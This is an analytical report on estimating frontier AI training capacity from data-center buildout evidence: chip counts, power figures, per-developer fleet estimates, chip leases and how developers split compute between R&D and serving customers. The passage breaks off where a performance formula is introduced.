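# How much of the AI data-center buildout counts as frontier training capacity

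## What do data-center trackers count, and what do timeline forecasts need?

AI data centers are buildings that house specialized processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Companies have built them quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and outsiders can observe much of the construction. Chip makers publish their revenue, local governments publish building and air-quality permits, and satellites photograph the cooling equipment. Researchers use this public information on AI computing capacity, or "buildout evidence", to estimate how much computing power ("compute") the world's AI chips could deliver.

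Some forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, are based partly on estimates of the world's total AI compute. But the relevant quantity for those forecasts is usually how much compute one developer can put into improving one model or line of models. That figure is much smaller than the world total, and the public data don't include it.

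### One model, from experiment to product

Researchers in this field measure computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or divisions that train the most capable general models. Their work on a new language model starts well before they train the model itself. Researchers train many smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and learning methods, and discard most of them. They also run existing models to write or filter training data. The next stage is pre-training, one long job in which software feeds a large network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers after each batch so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. Thousands of chips each process part of every batch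 and must combine their results before the next step, so a slow link between two groups of chips can hold up all of them.

The pre-trained network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training fixes that, and a large part of it is now reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a math problem or a programming job. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the training software shifts the network toward those that scored well. Producing rollouts is a form of inference, which means running a trained model to get output.

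The final training run, which produces the released model, consists of pre-training and post-training. Running the model for customers after release is also inference, and it continues for as long as people use the product. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses for experiments, data generation and training, rather than for serving customers. What counts as R&D depends on the purpose of the work, so a rollout counts and a chatbot's reply to a paying user does not, even though the chips do nearly the same thing in both cases.

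### Why forecasters use training compute, and which kind

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, and they call this growth a major driver of better AI capabilities. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of roughly 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Such a steady trend appeals to forecasters, who can guess how much training compute a transformative system would need and extend the trend to the date when it reaches that amount. The guess is uncertain, but the supply of compute at least looks measurable.

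What a forecaster should count as supply depends on how they think progress happens. If a model's ability depends mostly on the size of its training run, the forecaster needs to know the largest feasible single run. This is the most FLOP that one developer could put into one model, given the chips it can get to work together and the time it is willing to wait. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, forecast a similar quantity, projecting that the largest individual runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

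A training run can be "feasible" in the sense that a company has enough chips, even if it would be unwise to use them that way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* considers a run that would have used around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. OpenAI had the chips, but an analyst quoted in the article thought that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for customers and for experiments.

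Someone who thinks that progress comes mainly from better methods should look at a leading developer's R&D compute instead. Researchers find those methods through experiments, and the final training run is only one use of that compute. If a developer doubled its R&D compute and used all of the increase for experiments, that would count as acceleration on this view, even if its next model were no larger than the last one.

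A developer could also reassign chips from serving customers to training if a much bigger run looked worth the lost revenue. This compute has little effect on a forecast that extends a trend, but it matters a good deal to anyone worried about a sudden jump above the trend after a breakthrough or under government pressure.

### Chips, watts and H100-equivalents

Trackers report none of these three quantities. They report chips sold, electrical power, and the size and progress of sites.

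To estimate how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold, Epoch AI takes the company's reported revenue from AI processors, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. This gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals of 4 million and 3 million, excluding China, which is decent agreement for an outside count. Estimates for other makers are less certain, and most of Epoch AI's intervals span a factor of about two.

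Site trackers start with physical data centers. The International Energy Agency follows 93 large "AI factories" by satellite and estimates that their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is useful for planning a power grid. But gigawatts measure electrical power, so estimating the number of chips requires further assumptions, and estimating the compute used in any training run requires still more.

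To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion looks only at peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the arrival of very advanced AI, uses the same unit but leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

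"8-bit" refers to how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip processes them faster. Halving the length roughly doubles the peak speed, so a run in the older 16-bit format gets about half as many operations out of the same chips. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use that format.

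H100e is based on chips' specified arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software, which matter more than arithmetic for some work. Epoch AI has built a separate index for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through long tasks with a great deal of text in memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), attributes most of the difference to Blackwell chips, which supplied about 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak compute. This index is also theoretical, and in a check with one real model, a Blackwell system reached about half the predicted throughput. A fleet's H100e is therefore a poor guide to how many customers it can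 serve. It is a better but still rough guide to training capacity, because arithmetic matters more in training.

Power figures are also ambiguous because they can refer to IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at the big cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. A given amount of power also supports more computing on newer chips. The table uses chip figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and its last column applies a peak PUE of 1.4 throughout.

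| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per gigawatt of IT power | H100e per gigawatt of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | about 690,000 | about 490,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | about 750,000 | about 540,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per processor) | 2.53 | 2,090 W | about 1,210,000 | about 860,000 |

A reported capacity of "one gigawatt" could therefore mean anything from half a million to 1.2 million H100e. OpenAI, for example, put its capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts without making clear which kind of power it meant. Epoch AI thinks IT power is much more likely, and its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate would be just over 1 million.

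### The naive conversion

With a stock of chips in H100e, the step to training compute is one multiplication:

training FLOP = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization × seconds of training

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the fraction of its chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other.

At 30% utilization, all the AI chips running in the world's data centers at the end of 2025 could perform about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days in 8-bit precision, or 4 × 10²⁸ in 16-bit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. If installation takes about a quarter of a year, about 16 million of these were operational compute, meaning chips installed and running in data centers. Their combined 8-bit peak is 3.2 × 10²² operations a second,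 or 9.5 × 10²¹ at 30% utilization. Multiplying that by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days gives the 8-bit total.

The 30% and the 100 days are round assumptions, and the result is proportional to each. Epoch AI and EPRI note that many frontier runs already last longer than 100 days. But no plausible choice of either number changes the result by a factor of ten.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. The naive world total is 80 to 160 times as large.

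The formula is probably not at fault, since it gives a plausible result for a single site. Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, had 200,000 Hopper-generation chips in March 2025, and Pilz and colleagues put its peak at 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 16-bit precision. Running at 30% utilization for 100 days, it would perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. The calculation assumes the utilization and run length, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. At the lower end of the gap, 16 million H100e is 80 times the capacity Colossus had in March 2025.

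The Grok 4 figure is the less certain one in this comparison. Developers rarely publish training compute any more, so outsiders estimate it from limited evidence. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than a remark that training cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars, from which it derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine. It marks its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 as speculative. "Largest known" may also mean only the largest that anyone could estimate, and several stronger models have come out since.

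The dates also don't match, because Grok 4 appeared half a year before the chip count. If the largest runs kept growing 5 times a year, one that finished at the end of 2025 would have used about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The gap would shrink, but it would still be between about 36 and 73 times. These figures are extrapolations, since no one has observed such a run.

Ordinary factors explain the rest. Companies other than the leading developer own or use many of the chips, and some chips are used to rank advertisements or videos, not for frontier models. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions. A developer also uses some of its own chips to serve customers, and part of what is left for R&D goes to experiments and data generation. The chips are also spread across separate sites, while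 pre-training needs fast connections among all the chips it uses.

Which deductions apply depends on what is being forecast. An estimate of a leading developer's R&D compute should exclude other companies' chips and the compute that serves customers, but include experiments. Separate sites matter much less for this estimate because most experiments fit inside one building. An estimate of redirectable compute also includes the customer-serving chips that the developer could really move. An estimate of the largest single training run needs all four deductions, though a determined developer might reduce the compute for customers and experiments for a few months. Each deduction applies to what the previous one left, so the errors multiply. If four retained fractions are each 30% too high, the final share is nearly three times the correct value.

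## Who gets to use the chips that are built?

The figure of 16 million operational H100e at the end of 2025 assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that if the lag is two quarters, only about 12 million of the 20 million sold were running. The lag matters this much because sales are growing so fast. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate about a quarter of all compute ever sold is less than three months old.

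There is little evidence on this lag. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware, but the recipient may be a server manufacturer, which still has to assemble the machines and ship them to a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it. By the end of that year it needed only weeks. Problems with a new product can also cause delays across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months.

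Epoch AI points out that a typical delay can mislead because delays vary from chip to chip. Suppose that two-thirds of chips wait a year and the others start work immediately. If the stock triples every year, 56% of the chips sold so far are running, but applying the typical one-year delay to all of them would give 33%. Long delays across the industry also tend not to last, since buyers who can't install chips eventually stop ordering more. Both points make 12 million look more like a pessimistic case than a central one, though nobody has counted the running chips directly.

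### Owners and users

Five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. All of them except Meta rent chips to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, and other companies own the vast majority of those they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A ranking by ownership would therefore put two of the leading developers near the bottom.

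The compute forecast in AI 2027 models chip owners and end users separately because of this problem. The most detailed public estimates by user come from the explorer that Epoch AI launched in September 2026. It counts the chips a developer has available for research, training and inference, even if some are idle. The explorer covered only American companies at launch (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026), so it left out the leading Chinese developers.

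The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with the main evidence for each and the main gap in that evidence. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Best evidence | Largest unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figure, 1.9 GW | What kind of power it meant |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's statement that half its AI compute goes to its cloud business | DeepMind's part of each half |
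| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of its power, 1.4 GW | Whether OpenAI was right |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimates of the chips Meta bought | The lab's part of them |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about chips at its sites | How much of a new phase was running |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If only 12 million were in operation, the share would be higher, but less than the 51% you get by dividing 6.1 million by 12 million. Epoch AI derives the Google and Meta figures from chips purchased, so a longer lag would reduce those figures too.

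Adding up the ends of the five intervals gives 4.3 to 8.8 million, but all five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. If the errors were independent, the total would probably lie between about 5.3 and 7.5 million, which is 33% to 47% of 16 million. This fits Epoch AI's more cautious statement that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

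Nobody has a full breakdown of the remaining 62%. Epoch AI thinks it probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute those teams have, so some of the 62% may be frontier compute too.

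### Estimates from power figures and chip counts

OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centers could draw at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. To estimate how many chips that power could run, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for the lag between sale and installation. It splits the added power among those chip models, then divides each share by the power one chip of that model needs. Epoch AI's estimate gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures refer to IT power.

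OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented compute in 2025. At plausible rental prices, that implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, which is very close to the estimate from power but has a wider range, from 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is 506,000 H100e and the estimate from power is 384,000.

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure for 2025. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. Epoch AI therefore allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newer ones. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e.

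The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, and 42% of OpenAI's fleet would be only about 730,000 H100e. But Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e alone. Another in Mississippi, with about 200,000, probably served Anthropic too. If so, a total of 730,000 would leave only about 60,000 for the Google and Nvidia chips that Anthropic also rents in large numbers. More likely, Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, or it paid less per unit of compute because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper.

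The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest because it starts from counts of actual chips. By the end of 2025, Colossus 1, the original site, had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2, a newer campus nearby, had 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to another 278,000 H100e. A second phase of similar size was running by April 2026, and Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of it was already running at the end of 2025. The lab probably also had 30,000 to 120,000 H100e elsewhere, mostly rented. Epoch AI's detailed documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e, while the launch table gives 615,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

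### DeepMind's part of Google

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.7 million were TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of the total were running. Google loses more to the lag than the world as a whole does, because its fleet grew faster, by a factor of about 3.7 in one year. The remaining step is to work out what fraction of the running chips served DeepMind, including the chips that run DeepMind's models for users:

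DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's part of the rest

DeepMind's share = 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

That gives 1.58 million H100e. The 50% is the only figure in this calculation that comes from Google. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said in 2025 that the company expected to allocate around half of its computing capacity to Google Cloud, which sells computing and software to other companies. It isn't clear whether she was measuring capacity in chips, watts or dollars.

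The 35% is a reasoned guess. Businesses that use Gemini, Google's main AI model, usually get it through Google Cloud, so part of the cloud half counts toward DeepMind. The rest goes to outside renters, including Anthropic, and to running other developers' models. Epoch AI doubts that Gemini's business customers needed more than 1 million H100e, since Anthropic leads that market and probably had less than 1 million for all its inference. The cloud half was between 1.6 and 2 million, so DeepMind's share of it was probably below 50%.

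The evidence on the other half, Google's internal uses, is mostly financial. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D that year and had roughly 900,000 H100e for that work. Google gets its chips more cheaply, so DeepMind could well have had as many for research, plus the chips that run the consumer version of Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. But Google also needs AI chips for maps, translation, self-driving cars and an advertising business with revenue similar to Meta's.

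An estimate from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, would push the share higher. It attributes roughly 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind training. Because that training isn't part of Google Cloud, it would take up four-fifths of the half Google uses internally, leaving one-fifth for everything else, including serving Gemini to consumers. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Google's 50–50 split between Cloud and internal use.

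The result depends mostly on the two guesses. If DeepMind's parts were 20% and 40%, its share would be 30% and its fleet about 1.0 million H100e. If they were 60% and 80%, its fleet would be 2.4 million, much larger than OpenAI's.

### Meta's recommendation systems

The algorithms that choose posts, videos and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users are now large neural networks too. Meta trains them on thousands of chips and credits them with much of its growth. They compete for hardware with the frontier models that Meta Superintelligence Labs develops.

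Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million running. It assigns just over half of those to the lab, with a 90% interval of 33% to 80%, and adds a little under 100,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have rented. Meta signed large cloud contracts late in the year, but probably few of the contracted chips were available by the end of December.

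Meta has never disclosed the split. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", meaning advertising and social media rather than generative AI. The lab could still have received most of the AI spending, because core spending also includes things other than AI. Suppose that 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and that the core business took 51% of the total, including the 30% spent outside AI. Recommendation systems would then have received 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending, and the lab would have received the other 70% of the AI spending.

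Outside estimates are closer to an even split. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 put recommendation systems at 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis estimates that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the lab. These are educated guesses, and Meta changed its priorities during 2025, when it hired AI researchers at enormous cost and promised them industry-leading compute. Epoch AI calls its own estimate "pretty rough".

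### Models on other companies' clouds

Cloud companies use some of their own chips to run AI developers' models for customers. A business can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, for example, or Anthropic's through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If OpenAI wanted more compute for research, it couldn't simply take over the chips that Microsoft uses for this service.

Whether the estimates include such chips depends on each developer's accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute, records all the revenue as its own and gives the cloud company a cut. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic therefore includes these chips, which made up roughly a tenth of its compute in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used, and until 2026 it recorded only 20% of the revenue. It has received no share since a renegotiation in April 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts probably exclude these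 chips, and that including them would increase its fleet by at most about 25%. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, from May 2026, the upper bound was 50%.

The difference in accounting makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it was. By the median estimates, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI. The ratio falls to about 61% if we exclude compute for cloud-hosted models for both companies, and to about 55% if we include it for both at the 25% figure. It makes sense to exclude this compute from estimates of training capacity because the developer can't reassign the chips. Anthropic's figure would then be nearer 1.1 million H100e.

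### The Colossus leases

Elon Musk's AI lab, which owned Colossus, used essentially all of both campuses until the spring of 2026. In May, SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted by Willison (2026), lists the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 at the same time.

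The site's purpose changed along with its user. Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly to raise usage limits for its paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. A tracker that still listed Colossus 1 as xAI's training cluster would have been wrong about both the user and the main use, even if its chip count was correct.

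Google later agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells equal to about 280,000 H100e. Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, has a smaller contract. Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else, thus rents computing capacity to Anthropic while renting it from SpaceX. By the third quarter, SpaceX earned its AI revenue mainly by renting out data centers rather than from its own models, as Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports.

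In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX had 1.4 million H100e, with about 1.1 million of them available to its own lab. The 1.1 million figure was soon outdated, because Anthropic has since agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, according to its October prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of the compute, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

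Anthropic didn't give a chip count, but Google's contract allows a rough estimate. At the price Google pays, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two campuses to about 2.1 million. Anthropic and Google together would then use more than half of the compute at SpaceX's main sites. The main uncertainty is the price, since Anthropic may have negotiated a different one.

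These assignments can also change quickly. Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's large contracts with Google and Amazon run until the 2030s, but it can leave them only if the supplier breaks the terms. Even so, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

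Public information from after September 2026 is mostly in dollars and gigawatts. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of that month, according to Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*, up from 1.0 gigawatt six months earlier. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, about four-fifths of what it reportedly spent in all of 2025. Its prospectus lists the kinds of chips it uses but doesn't include the number of each or how much power they draw. The December 2025 medians are therefore out of date for late 2026, but replacing them with the newer figures would require new assumptions about prices and chip types.

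### Why rivals' fleets don't add up to one run

The 6.1 million H100e total is a reasonable measure of how much of the buildout serves the five developers, but it doesn't indicate how large any training run could be. At 30% utilization for 100 days, the combined fleets could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit precision. OpenAI's fleet, at the median estimate, could perform about 9 × 10²⁷, less than a third of that, even if every chip went to one run. To do more in that time, OpenAI would need chips that its competitors are using to train and sell rival models.

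The total can also grow without making a larger training run possible. If SpaceXAI doubled its fleet from 615,000 H100e, the total would rise by 10%, but SpaceXAI would still have less compute than OpenAI, and the largest fleet would be no larger. The industry would gain a better-equipped competitor, which would repeat much of the same work on its own models.

A lease between rivals moves compute from one to the other. Once Anthropic rents Colossus 1, those chips belong in Anthropic's total and no longer in SpaceXAI's. Adding the chips SpaceX owns to the chips Anthropic uses would count the leased chips twice. A merger, however, can combine two fleets. SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, in 2026, and the two companies' teams now develop models together, so Epoch AI plans to count their compute as one.

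A forecast of the largest possible run should therefore start from the largest single fleet. It isn't certain which company had the largest fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI has the highest median estimate, at 1.74 million H100e, but DeepMind's interval extends to 2.5 million, and Anthropic or Meta could conceivably have been ahead. Because any of these fleets might have been larger than its median estimate, the best estimate for the largest fleet is somewhat higher than OpenAI's median. If the errors in the estimates are independent, there is about an even chance that the largest fleet exceeded 1.9 million H100e, or 12% of the world's operational compute. The company with that fleet still had to use it to serve customers and run experiments as well as train new models.

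## How much of a developer's compute goes to serving customers?

Frontier developers don't publish how many of their chips serve customers. The public evidence is mostly financial and comes from figures companies showed investors, leaked accounts, and, since October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing. By these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent about half or more of their compute budgets on R&D. Anthropic's R&D share grew even while its paying customers were hitting usage limits.

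### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, which derived these figures from press reports about documents that OpenAI gave investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of spending that OpenAI amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies actual spending of $2 billion, and added this to training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training.

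On these figures, R&D got 74% of the compute budget. The share would be 77% if OpenAI spread the research cost over three years instead of two, so that assumption matters little. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026, are broadly consistent with them. Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of providing a service, was $2.65 billion in 2024. Even if all of that was inference, R&D still got 65% of the compute budget.

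The evidence for 2025 is less consistent. Epoch AI says that OpenAI divided its compute "roughly evenly" between R&D and inference. But according to the leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, a split of 64% to 36%. If the whole R&D payment was for compute, an even split would require at least $10.59 billion of inference. OpenAI's cost of revenue from all suppliers was only $7.5 billion, so at least $3.1 billion of inference would have to be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. It could be in the $5.73 billion sales and marketing line, if OpenAI records the cost of free ChatGPT users there.

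The Microsoft payments are also an imperfect measure of compute. They totaled $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on rented compute from all its suppliers. Either some of the payments covered other things or the $16.3 billion figure is too low. An R&D share between a half and two-thirds fits the evidence for 2025.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI used figures that The Information reported in December 2025. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion that year on training its models, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. Anthropic also expected $4.5 billion of revenue with a gross margin of 40%, so the direct costs of its service would be the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. If those costs were all inference, R&D got 60% of the compute budget.

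Anthropic's prospectus supports the sum of Epoch AI's two figures. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, 8% more than that sum, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to work out that paying customers accounted for at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Free access to Claude accounted for at most another 5% and 7% in those periods. That leaves at least 51% and 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

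"Own use" is broader than R&D. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Writing training software counts as R&D, but some of that code could be for other things, such as a billing page, so the share that went to R&D in the strict sense could be somewhat below 66%.

The table also includes two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Inference includes serving free users where the source gives a figure for it.

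| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | R&D share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | Zitron |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.1 billion | at least 51% | Tom's Hardware |
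| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

MiniMax and Z.ai had revenue of $53 million and $27 million in these periods. They had so few customers to serve that they are a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google divides its compute.

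There is no comparable split for OpenAI in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but has postponed its own listing until 2027. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, but there seems to be no public figure for how its lab divides compute between training Grok and serving users.

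In a projection attributed to Epoch AI, training stays near 5% of AI compute until 2030. The attribution can't be traced to a source, so it's unclear what the figure counts as training. It can't count all R&D compute, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's R&D alone took about a tenth of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, if OpenAI used half of its chips for R&D and Anthropic used 60%. The 5% figure would make more sense if it covered only final training runs.

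### From dollars to chips

The share of a developer's compute budget that goes to R&D can differ from the share of its chips used for R&D, because prices per H100e vary with the type of chip and the contract. If a developer spends equal amounts on R&D and inference but pays 30% less per H100e for inference chips, inference gets 59% of the chips.

Such differences are likely at Anthropic, which rents Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips on very different terms and buys short-term compute at a higher price when demand exceeds the capacity it has booked. It treats all of this as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the costs between research and serving customers, so part of the split may reflect an accounting rule.

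Annual spending is also a poor match for a year-end chip count. Anthropic's compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion (329%) higher than a year earlier. That implies about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves nearly $3 billion, or 40% of the year's total, for the last quarter. This helps explain why Anthropic's 2025 spending looked too small for the fleet it had in December.

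If the $2.7 billion estimate for inference is right, the share of compute spending that went to paying customers fell from 44% in the first half of 2025 to about 34% in the second. A figure near 30%, between the shares for the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, is therefore a better estimate for the December 2025 fleet than the 2025 average.

### Why R&D and inference might be of similar size

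Both companies' splits are fairly close to even, compared with the 10-to-1 or 100-to-1 ratios one could imagine. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* offers a theoretical reason. It starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because training also involves working out how to adjust the network. Training and inference therefore needed similar amounts of compute, which would be a strange coincidence unless something kept them in balance.

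The proposed explanation is that developers can substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. They can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, which takes more compute up front but less for every answer. Or they can use less compute on training and let the model reason at length or try a problem several times. As a rule of thumb, a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson estimates that each such technique can reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10.

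Suppose that performance depends on training compute T and inference compute I as follows:

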